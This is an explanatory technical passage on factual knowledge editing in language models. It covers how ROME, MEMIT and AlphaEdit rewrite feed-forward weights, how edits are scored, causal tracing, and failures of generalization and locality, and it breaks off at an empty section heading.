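# Ripple Effects and Generalization Failures of Factual Knowledge Edits

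## What a factual edit is and how it is tested

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing a trained language model's output about one fact. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The facts it can produce without outside information are stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A knowledge edit is a targeted change to those weights, meant to replace one fact and leave the rest alone.

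An edit can fail in two ways. The edited model may give the new answer to the question used for the edit but the old answer to a question that depends on it. It may also change its answers about facts the edit was not meant to affect. Researchers use "ripple effect" for a change in another fact that should follow from the edit, though some papers also use the term for unwanted changes. Unwanted changes are also called spillover.

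The practical reason to edit a model is that its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and retraining it from scratch is usually too expensive a way to record a new prime minister. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, still give outdated and incorrect knowledge as the reason for the field. Some researchers also want to use editing to remove private or harmful information. Others edit to learn how a network stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, presented ROME, the best-known editor, as a tool for studying storage and said it was not practical for large-scale use.

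### The fact triple and a running example

Most of the field writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, which *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) abbreviates as (s, r, o → o\*). *MQuAKE* queries a model for a fact by inserting the subject into a hand-written template for the relation and letting the model complete the sentence.

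The example to keep in mind concerns Fernando Santos, a football manager born in Lisbon:

(Fernando Santos, citizen of, Portugal → United Kingdom)

The prompt is "Fernando Santos is a citizen of", and after the edit the model should continue with "United Kingdom". The new statement is deliberately false, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the model learned it from the edit or from its original training. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) presents the same edit as a short invented biography, in which Santos is still born in Lisbon, works for a London football academy in the early 2000s and later becomes a naturalized citizen. The triple specifies only his citizenship, not how it fits with the rest of his life.

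### Where a model could keep a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 of them and GPT-J has 28; these two openly available models, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, served for much of the early work on editing. The vector for one token at one depth is a hidden state. Writing *h* for the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, Meng and colleagues describe a layer as a sum:

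$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term *a* comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Santos" can reflect the "Fernando" before it. The term *m* comes from the feed-forward block (many papers write MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

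Editing work concentrates on the feed-forward block, which consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the incoming vector into a pattern of activations *k*, and the second matrix, *W*, multiplies that pattern to give the output *m* = *Wk*. Mor Geva and others had interpreted this as a lookup table, with *k* as the key and *m* as the value. Building on that interpretation, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that when the model processes the last token of a subject's name, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers receive a vector that encodes the subject and return one that encodes its memorized properties. Under this hypothesis, attention in later layers then copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. For Santos, the key would be the activation pattern at the second token of his name, and part of the value would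 favor "Portugal" after "is a citizen of". If the hypothesis is correct, changing *W* so that the same key returns a different value should change his citizenship and little else.

### Ways of making an edit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, divide editors by whether they alter the weights. Five families matter for what follows.

- **Locate-then-edit** methods first identify the weights that appear to hold a fact and then compute a direct change to them; ROME, which writes one fact, and MEMIT, which writes many together, are the standard examples.
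- **Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training for a few steps on the new statement, often in one layer only and sometimes with a cap on how far any weight may move.
- **Learned editors** such as MEND train a second network that takes the weight change fine-tuning would have made and converts it into a better-targeted one.
- **External memory** methods leave the model as it is: SERAC stores the edits, uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls under one of them, and if so passes the question to a small separate model.
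- **In-context editing** puts the new fact into the prompt, with or without worked examples of how to use it, and relies on the model to take it from there.

Only the first three are knowledge edits in the strict sense, because they change the model's weights. The other two are a natural baseline for them, because they show what a model can do with a new fact when the fact is in its prompt. A prompt holds a limited number of facts, though, so a long list of edits requires a search step to pick the relevant ones, and the search can miss some. Weight editing requires access to the weights, which customers of closed commercial models do not have.

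Yao and colleagues timed ten edits to GPT-J and found that MEND took about half a second, while ROME took well over two minutes. But MEND had first needed more than seven hours of training, and SERAC more than thirty-six. ROME needs no training, but it depends on statistics computed once over a large body of text, which can itself take hours or days.

### Four measures

An edit has a scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change. Inside the scope the edited model should give the new answer, and outside it the model should behave as before. Testers cannot check every input, so they sample from several sets of prompts. Write *f* for the original model and *f′* for the edited one, and let the symbol **1**[...] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The definitions that Yao and colleagues give then come to these averages:

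$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in E}\;\mathbf{1}[f'(x)=y]$$

$$\text{Paraphrase generalization} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in N}\;\mathbf{1}[f'(x)=y]$$

$$\text{Portability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in P}\;\mathbf{1}[f'(x)=y]$$

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in O}\;\mathbf{1}[f'(x)=f(x)]$$

*E* contains the prompts used for the edits, *N* their rewordings, *P* questions whose answers follow from the edits, and *O* unrelated questions. In each pair, *y* is the answer the edited model should give.

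**Efficacy**, which many papers call reliability, is the easiest test to pass. The edited model passes if it completes "Fernando Santos is a citizen of" with "United Kingdom".

**Paraphrase generalization** is whether the edit holds when the prompt is reworded, for example as "What is the nationality of Fernando Santos?" or "Fernando Santos holds the citizenship of". A model that succeeds on the original prompt but fails on these has memorized a sentence rather than learned the new fact.

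**Locality**, or specificity, measures whether facts the edit should not change stay the same. The model should still complete "Cristiano Ronaldo is a citizen of" with Portugal and give Lisbon as Santos's birthplace. The formula compares the edited model with the original model, not with the truth, so a model that wrongly made Ronaldo a Spaniard before the edit is not penalized for repeating the mistake afterwards. Yao and colleagues also use a harder variant that puts the edited statement before the unrelated one: "Fernando Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom. Cristiano Ronaldo is a citizen of". The first sentence makes the wrong answer more likely, so this variant is more likely to reveal an edit that has weakened the model's knowledge of neighboring facts.

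In the same paper, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called **portability**, because paraphrases mostly change a few words and do not test the consequences of an edit. It has three parts. The first replaces the subject's name with an alias, so an edit about table tennis is tested with a question about ping pang. The second reverses the relation. After an edit to the name of someone's spouse, for example, the tester asks whom the new spouse is married to. This part does not suit the running example, because the United Kingdom has millions of citizens and the reversed question has no single right answer. Yao and colleagues hand-picked relations such as spouse and father for the same reason. The third part, one-hop reasoning, does suit the example, since the answer to "What is the capital of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen?" should now be London.

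A wrong answer to that question could come from the edit or from the model lacking the second fact it needs, that London is the capital of the United Kingdom. Yao and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose second fact the model already had, which they judged by whether the right object appeared among its ten most likely completions. This filter is lenient because a model that ranks the correct object ninth passes despite recalling the fact weakly. Some portability failures probably result from that weak recall rather than from the edit.

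### zsRE and CounterFact

Most published scores come from two collections of test cases. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) began in 2017 as a question-answering dataset, and researchers adapted it to editing in 2021. One record is about a tank, the Panzer 58. The edit question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the new answer is 1958. The record also includes a clumsy rewording of the question, produced by machine-translating it into another language and back. The locality question, drawn from a separate set of search queries, is when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, an event unrelated to tanks.

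Both halves of a zsRE record are easy to pass. The new answers are true, so a model may have seen them in training. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer to 22.2% of the edit questions before any editing. The locality questions are so remote from the edits that they reveal little damage. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing, across seven methods.

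Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder on both counts. It contains 21,919 records, each with a false statement to which the unedited model assigns a low probability. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and includes two rewordings and ten neighborhood prompts about other organizations that are headquartered in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society. Meng and colleagues chose neighbors that share the old object because these subjects probably lie close to the edited one inside the model, where spillover is most likely. Other prompts invite free text, for instance about how to reach the university's headquarters, and the testers compare the result with Wikipedia articles on things in Glasgow.

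For CounterFact, efficacy is the share of records in which the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the edit prompt. The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to the rewordings. The neighborhood score reverses it, since the old object should still be more probable for the neighbors. Results for fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J show why all three scores are needed. Unrestricted fine-tuning reached 100% efficacy, but the neighborhood score fell from 83.0% to 10.3% because the model now favored the new object for nearly all the neighbors. With a cap on the weight changes, efficacy was 99.6% and the neighborhood score 78.6%, but only 47.9% of rewordings succeeded. Meng and colleagues combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which a single low score reduces sharply. It was 25.5 for the unrestricted version and 68.7 for the capped one.

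Comparing two probabilities is a weak test of what the model would write. Suppose that after the edit the model gives the United Kingdom a probability of 2%, Portugal 1% and Brazil 60%. The edit counts as a success because the United Kingdom is more likely than Portugal, but the model writes "Brazil". Scoring on zsRE is stricter. It checks token by token whether the desired answer is the model's top choice and gives partial credit for a partly correct answer. Newer test sets let the model write freely and search the text for the expected string.

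Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested the same editors with all three procedures and found that the choice of procedure can reverse their ranking. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT came first of four editors under the probability comparison, at 0.866, and last under the token-by-token check, at 0.312. String search can pass an answer that contains the target string for an unrelated reason. Given the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one edited model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, some sentences later, that he was born in Rome. The answer passed because the target string was "Rome". An editor's success rate therefore means little without the scoring rule used, and rates from different test sets are not directly comparable.

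The question matters beyond facts because some proposals in AI safety would change a model's internals to remove, for example, a dangerous belief or a bad disposition, and they assume that a local change has the intended effect everywhere. Yao and colleagues list personality, emotions, opinions and beliefs among the things that editing could alter, but they tested none of them. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. An edit request determines the model's output only on the text of the request, and many different sets of weights can fit that text equally well but disagree on every other prompt. What the model does elsewhere therefore depends on the editing method and the model's prior training. The same paper reports that recent chat models, edited with older methods and then questioned in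 ordinary conversation, often did carry the new fact into complex answers, so failure to generalize is not a fixed property of editing. Such failures can be measured for factual edits because the right answer to a question about Santos's nationality, for example, is not in dispute.

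## How rank-one and mass edits rewrite the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), its successor MEMIT and the later AlphaEdit all change *W*, the second matrix of a transformer's feed-forward block, which turns a key *k* into an output *m* = *Wk*. Each method finds its change by solving a least-squares problem whose solution is an explicit formula. The formula also gives the edit's effect on every other key, so it helps explain which other answers are likely to change.

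### Causal tracing

An editor first has to decide which layer to change. To do this, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the experimenter stores every hidden state. The second run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" much less probable. The third run keeps the noise but restores one stored hidden state, at one token and one layer, and continues the computation from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information about the answer.

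They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Two places in the network proved important, the last token of the prompt in the last layers and the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from there. At the second, restoring a single hidden state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs around that site recovered 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs at that token recovered 1.6.

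The feed-forward figure comes from restoring ten consecutive layers together, because restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect. The evidence therefore points to a band of layers rather than a single location for each fact. From this, Meng and colleagues drew the bold conclusion that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle layers. If so, an editor could write the whole fact into one of those layers and leave the others unchanged.

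Meng and colleagues' reason for using the last token of the subject is easier to accept. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Santos" is the first position at which "Fernando Santos" is available. They also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and paraphrase generalization peaked at the 18th of the 48 layers.

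### ROME: one key and one value

With the layer and the token fixed, ROME needs a key to serve as the address and a value to store there.

The edit key *k* is the activation pattern that enters *W* at the last token of the subject. This pattern depends somewhat on the words before the subject, so ROME generates 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, puts each in front of "Fernando Santos", and averages the resulting keys.

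The value *v* is the output that *W* should return for this key. ROME finds *v* by gradient descent on the output vector, with all the weights frozen. The optimization favors a vector that makes "United Kingdom" probable after "Fernando Santos is a citizen of". It also penalizes any change in the model's predictions after "Fernando Santos is a", so that the model still identifies him as a football manager.

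The remaining step is to change *W* so that *k* returns *v*. Many matrices would do that, and ROME chooses the one that disturbs the existing memory least. Suppose that training left *W* as the best least-squares fit between a collection of stored keys, the columns of a matrix *K*, and their values *V*. ROME then solves

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

Let *C* = *KKᵀ*. Up to scale, *C* is the uncentered covariance of the keys, which shows which directions in key space the model uses often. The real *K* is unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from the keys the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia text.

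The original matrix satisfies *WC* = *VKᵀ*. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives *W′C* = *VKᵀ* + Λ*kᵀ*. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*W′* − *W*)*C* = Λ*kᵀ*, and choosing Λ so that *W′k* = *v* gives the update:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}$$

The edit is rank-one because its numerator is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The column, *v* − *Wk*, is the residual, or the difference between the target output and the matrix's current output. The row determines how much of that residual the edit adds to the output for each incoming key.

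### What the edit does to every other key

Every token of every text that passes through the edited layer now meets *W′* instead of *W*. For an arbitrary key *q*, the change in output follows directly from the formula:

$$W'q - Wq = (v - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)\cdot q}{(C^{-1}k)\cdot k}$$

The fraction is a single number, the overlap of *q* with the edit key, and it equals 1 when *q* = *k*. So the edit can move other outputs only along the direction of the residual, and the overlap determines how far.

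A case with two dimensions shows this in numbers. Let *C* and *W* both be the identity matrix, *k* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 2). Before the edit *Wk* = (1, 0), so the residual is (−1, 2), and the edited matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

It returns (0, 2) for *k*, as required. The output for the key (0.8, 0.6) changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 2.2), a shift of (−0.8, 1.6), which is 0.8 times the residual. The output for the key (0, 1) is still (0, 1) because that key is orthogonal to *k*.

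If (0.8, 0.6) is the key the model produces for "Santos" in a rewording such as "What is the nationality of Fernando Santos?", the shift is welcome, because the rewording picks up most of the new fact. If it is instead the key for Cristiano Ronaldo, the same shift pushes the model's answer about Ronaldo toward British citizenship. The update is the same in both cases because *C* contains no information about which keys belong to rewordings and which to other people. Paraphrase generalization and spillover therefore depend on the same quantity, and an edit that generalizes better to rewordings also spills over more onto other people, unless the two groups of keys happen to lie in different directions.

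*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the overlap matters for rewordings. For 500 cases from the MQuAKE dataset, the researchers extracted GPT-J's subject keys for the edit prompt and for a rewording, then measured their cosine similarity, which equals the overlap when *C* is the identity and both keys have length one. The similarity averaged about 0.80 at layer 5 and declined steadily to about 0.50 at layer 25. Accuracy on reworded questions also fell as they moved the edit to later layers. Similarity and accuracy could both follow depth for separate reasons, but the formula predicts this pattern.

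The words after a name cannot influence the key at the name, so "Fernando Santos is a citizen of" and "Fernando Santos was born in" give the matrix the same key at "Santos", and both receive the full residual. Whether the model still gives Lisbon as his birthplace depends on how later layers use the new value, and the editor's only safeguard is the penalty applied while searching for *v*. The edit can also fail to carry over to a prompt that does not contain the subject. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. The second sentence starts from Seattle, which has a different key.

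The overlap also does not always produce a wrong answer. A neighbor's output may move by a third of the residual and still leave "Portugal" the most probable word, because the later layers are nonlinear and the old answer may have a wide margin. The size of the residual matters too, since it multiplies the overlap. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied models whose knowledge they controlled. Their results suggest that edits cause wider side effects when the subject has relationships with many objects or when the model holds the subject's facts firmly. How vulnerable another fact was depended partly on how similar its relation was to the edited one.

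### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

An editor could apply ROME repeatedly, but each new edit moves the outputs for earlier edit keys by whatever overlap they have with the new one, and the constraint holds exactly only for the latest fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solved for all the new facts together. Put the new keys side by side as the columns of *K*₁ and the desired outputs as the columns of *M*₁. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old associations and the new ones combined. The solution adds to *W* the matrix

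$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

*R* holds one residual per new fact. *C*₀ is again the covariance of ordinary keys, now multiplied by λ, typically 15,000, which sets the weight of old knowledge relative to new knowledge.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which is to preserve the old associations while memorizing the new. ROME imposes the new fact as an equality. MEMIT treats it as one more error to minimize, so it may fall short. For a single edit, MEMIT's formula reduces to

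$$\Delta q = (m - Wk)\,\frac{(C_0^{-1}k)\cdot q}{1 + (C_0^{-1}k)\cdot k}$$

where *m* is the desired output. This is ROME's expression with an extra 1 in the denominator. In the two-dimensional case, with *C*₀ as the identity, the edit key itself moves by only half the residual and (0.8, 0.6) by 0.4 of it. The ratio between them is still 0.8. The soft version reduces the edit and its spread together without making the edit more selective. With many edits, a key moves by a weighted sum of all their residuals, so a rewording of one fact can also pick up pieces of others.

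MEMIT compensates for the shortfall by spreading the edit over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had implicated feed-forward blocks. For each fact, MEMIT first uses a gradient search similar to ROME's to find the hidden state that layer 8 should have at the last subject token. It then edits the layers in ascending order, giving layer 3 a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 gets the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer, since each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

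*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends the algebra to edits made one after another. Each edit adds an interference term to what the matrix returns for the other facts, and the term's size depends on how much the facts' representations overlap. If the representations were perfectly orthogonal, at right angles like (1, 0) and (0, 1), the term would be zero and lossless editing would be possible. But language models appear to pack more features into their vectors than the vectors have dimensions (the "superposition" of the title), which would make some overlap unavoidable.

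### AlphaEdit: writing only in unused directions

MEMIT trades off preserving old knowledge against storing new facts accurately. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this tradeoff by confining the edit to directions that old knowledge does not use. It collects the keys for 100,000 fact triples, drawn at random from Wikipedia, into a matrix *K*₀, and uses "null space" to mean the set of directions orthogonal to all of these keys. If a change to *W* responds only to those directions, the output for every key in *K*₀ stays unchanged.

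The method finds the directions from the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which no preserved key has any component. AlphaEdit collects these in a matrix *Û* and forms the projection *P* = *ÛÛᵀ*, which strips from any vector the part that lies outside the null space. The editing problem becomes

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

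Here *V*₁ holds the desired outputs. The first term fits the new facts and the second keeps the change small. The third protects edits from earlier rounds, whose keys are the columns of *K*ₚ. The change added to the weights is then

$$\Delta P = R\,K_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I)^{-1}$$

Fang and colleagues point out that this differs from MEMIT's formula by little more than the inserted *P*, which an editor has to compute only once per model.

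The proof that preserved knowledge does not change requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which almost never occur in practice. The method counts every direction with an eigenvalue of 10⁻² or less as part of the null space, so the preserved keys do have small components there. The 100,000 triples are also a sample, and the proof does not cover facts outside it.

The two-dimensional case shows which keys an edit disturbs. The edit is the same, with *k* = (1, 0), but different row vectors produce different overlaps. In the second line, *C* has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, which describes a model whose keys tend to have both coordinates large together, as (0.8, 0.6) does. In the third line, all preserved keys lie along (0.8, 0.6), and the edit must succeed exactly, with AlphaEdit's penalty on size removed.

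| Rule for the edit | Row vector | Overlap at *k* | Overlap at (0.8, 0.6) | Overlap at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, *C* = identity | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| ROME, correlated *C* | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Null-space constraint | (1, −1.33) | 1 | 0 | −1.33 |

Each row of the table protects the common key more than the row before it and disturbs the uncommon key (0, 1) more. ROME's *C* shifts the disturbance toward rarely used directions, and the null-space constraint does so completely. Real keys have thousands of coordinates instead of two, which leaves far more room for the edit, so the disturbance is usually much smaller than in the table. It still affects whatever the sample of preserved keys missed, and a rewording whose key lies entirely in the protected directions will not pick up the new fact at all.

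*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the natural signal in a model's hidden representations is very weak in some directions, so a small change to the weights can be large relative to that signal. The analysis concerns hidden representations in general, but if it also holds for the inputs to *W*, AlphaEdit writes in exactly the directions where the model is most fragile.

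### The scores in the original papers

All three papers report CounterFact scores, using the benchmark's lenient comparison of two probabilities. The rows with one edit come from Meng and colleagues, those with 10,000 edits from their MEMIT paper, and those with 2,000 from Fang and colleagues. The last column gives the unedited model's neighborhood score, which is the realistic ceiling for locality.

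| Editor | Model | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Neighborhood, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| ROME, repeated | GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT | GPT-NeoX (20B) | 10,000 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 81.6 |
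| MEMIT, repeated | LLaMA3 (8B) | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit | LLaMA3 (8B) | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |

ROME was an advance for single edits. Every other method that Meng and colleagues tested either failed on many rewordings of the edited fact or changed the model's answers about many neighboring subjects. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME-edited GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text consistent with the new fact than the text from capped fine-tuning, but they also found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic fluency score did not detect.

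After 10,000 edits, ROME's three scores were all about 50, which is what choosing at random between the old and new objects would give. MEMIT did much better, though it took more than seven hours to write the 10,000 facts. With few edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on rewordings and slightly worse on neighbors, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's hard constraint. The overlap formula predicts the same tradeoff, because a stronger edit changes everything near it more.

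AlphaEdit's neighborhood score is far above MEMIT's in the same test, but it is still 21.6 points below the unedited model's, despite a proof that preserved knowledge does not change. The neighbors in CounterFact may not be among the 100,000 sampled triples, and the near-zero eigenvalues also allow some change. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit improved on MEMIT mostly in locality, since MEMIT's efficacy there was already 98.6.

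Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores with the original code, but their edited models often wrote incoherent text, and they could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the code caused this. Among newer models, AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where efficacy ended at 48.9 and 45.3. Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state, so the residual added may differ from the one the formula writes. They suspect that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 because of the way the model merges matrices that other models keep separate. The method's protection also weakened after roughly 5,000 edits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits AlphaEdit and a newer method, CrispEdit, with having largely reduced the side effects of ROME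 and MEMIT, which is a fair description of AlphaEdit's original tests but overstates its success beyond them.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing, since editing the site that tracing identified worked. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference one fact at a time. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work better for facts that tracing places in that layer than for facts it places elsewhere.

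"Does Localization Inform Editing?" uses 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, it measures the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five layers at a time. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that the restoration recovers. The paper then edits the fact with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and scores each edit by the increase in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

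At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both raised the total only to 94.8%. Tracing often placed a fact in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed it.

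ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with paraphrase and neighborhood scores, on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL and with a second localization method, and reached the same conclusion each time.

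They also changed the task to bring it closer to what tracing measures. Besides writing a false object, they tried to restore the output that the noise had produced, erase the true object, make the true object more probable, and make the model produce the true object while the subject was still noisy. They ran these tasks with ROME, MEMIT and capped fine-tuning of one or five layers. Knowing where a fact is stored should help most with erasing it, but it did not help. Only the last task, which copies the conditions of tracing, showed a clear positive relationship between the tracing effect and editing success, and even there the tracing effect explained only about 3% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

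Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing because it identified the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where information about a fact travels during a run, not where a change would be most effective. They explain the mismatch by saying that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because the layers' outputs add up, an edit in one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, that the middle layers are interchangeable. If they are, ROME's success at a layer is not good evidence that the fact was stored there.

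The layer to edit is best chosen by testing edits at several layers and including reworded prompts, because efficacy alone is a poor guide. When He et al. tested 100 CounterFact cases on GPT-J, efficacy fell only from 100 to 94 between layer 5 and layer 20, while the paraphrase score fell from 99.5 to 73.0. On reworded MQuAKE questions, which require the model to produce the answer itself, the score fell from 92.5% to 31.7% when the edited fact was the first of the two in a question. The declining similarity of subject keys explains the effect of layer choice better than the traced location of the fact does.

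If an edit outweighs the old fact without removing it, the old fact should still be somewhere in the model. He et al. found the original answer among the ten most probable next tokens in 46% of cases after a ROME edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) attributes the success of both ROME and MEMIT to "overattention", in which the model attends too strongly to the edited information. The paper describes a sparse mask, trained on a handful of edits, that switches off a small part of the network. The mask restored the original answers for edited facts outside its training set, and ROME edits made while it was active succeeded less often.

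## Whether the new fact survives rewording

ROME scores almost perfectly on CounterFact's paraphrase test, but the test is lenient, and its rewordings all keep the subject's name. Researchers use "generalization" for several different requirements on an edited model, and an edit whose key comes from the last token of the subject should meet some of them far more easily than others.

### Four kinds of rewording

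Edits should generally survive paraphrasing, because a paraphrase keeps the name and changes only the words around it. Later words cannot alter the key at the name, so a prompt that starts with the name, such as "Fernando Santos holds the citizenship of", receives the whole edit. Words before the name do change the key, so a prompt such as "What is the nationality of Fernando Santos?" may receive only part of the new value.

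"Fernando Santos is not a citizen of" also produces the same key, so the edit pushes the model toward "United Kingdom" unless later layers correct for the "not". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negated and fact-checking prompts and concluded that even the best editing methods often succeed through shortcuts.

An alias changes the name, for example to "the coach of Portugal's 2016 European champions", so the key at the end of the phrase is a different vector. The edit carries over only if the layers before it have already resolved both names to nearly the same representation. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6, which leaves few layers for that. Evidence here is thin. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example rather than a measurement, in which a model answers correctly about "the president of the U.S." but fails on "the U.S. leader".

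A reversed question gives the object and asks for the subject. For example, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the answer to "What is the capital of England?" should be Paris. But the question does not contain "Paris", so the edit will probably fail, as it does for the Space Needle when the sentence starts from Seattle.

A long free answer, such as an article about Santos, repeats his name, and each full mention triggers the edit. The new citizenship should therefore appear somewhere in the text. But a rank-one update doesn't make the other sentences agree with the new citizenship, and "he" or "the coach" produces a different key, which may not trigger the edit.

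### Teacher forcing

Many published scores use teacher forcing, in which the scorer feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while testing each later one. The scorer appends the whole correct answer to the question and runs the model over it once, a procedure that *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) contrasts with ordinary generation. For a question *x* and a correct answer of *n* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the usual score is

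$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_t\; p(t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}) = y_i\right]$$

In ordinary use, the model conditions on the tokens it has already written. Suppose the answer is "United Kingdom" and each word is one token. A model that still treats Santos as Portuguese writes "Portugal", which is wrong. Under teacher forcing, the scorer supplies "United" anyway, the model predicts "Kingdom", and it gets half credit for a fact it never learned. The scorer also checks only *n* positions, so it ignores anything the model would have written after the answer.

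In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3 8B Instruct on zsRE questions with and without teacher forcing. Before any editing, the model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without it. After a sequence of AlphaEdit edits, it scored 92.1% on reworded questions with teacher forcing and 67.8% when it had to write the exact answer itself.

Teacher forcing also raises the unedited model's scores, so it distorts the final scores more than the measured improvement from editing. On rewordings, AlphaEdit's gain over the unedited model was 47.2 points with teacher forcing and 51.5 without. For UltraEdit, a newer editor, the gain shrank from 38.2 points with teacher forcing to 32.9 without.

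### The Mirage study

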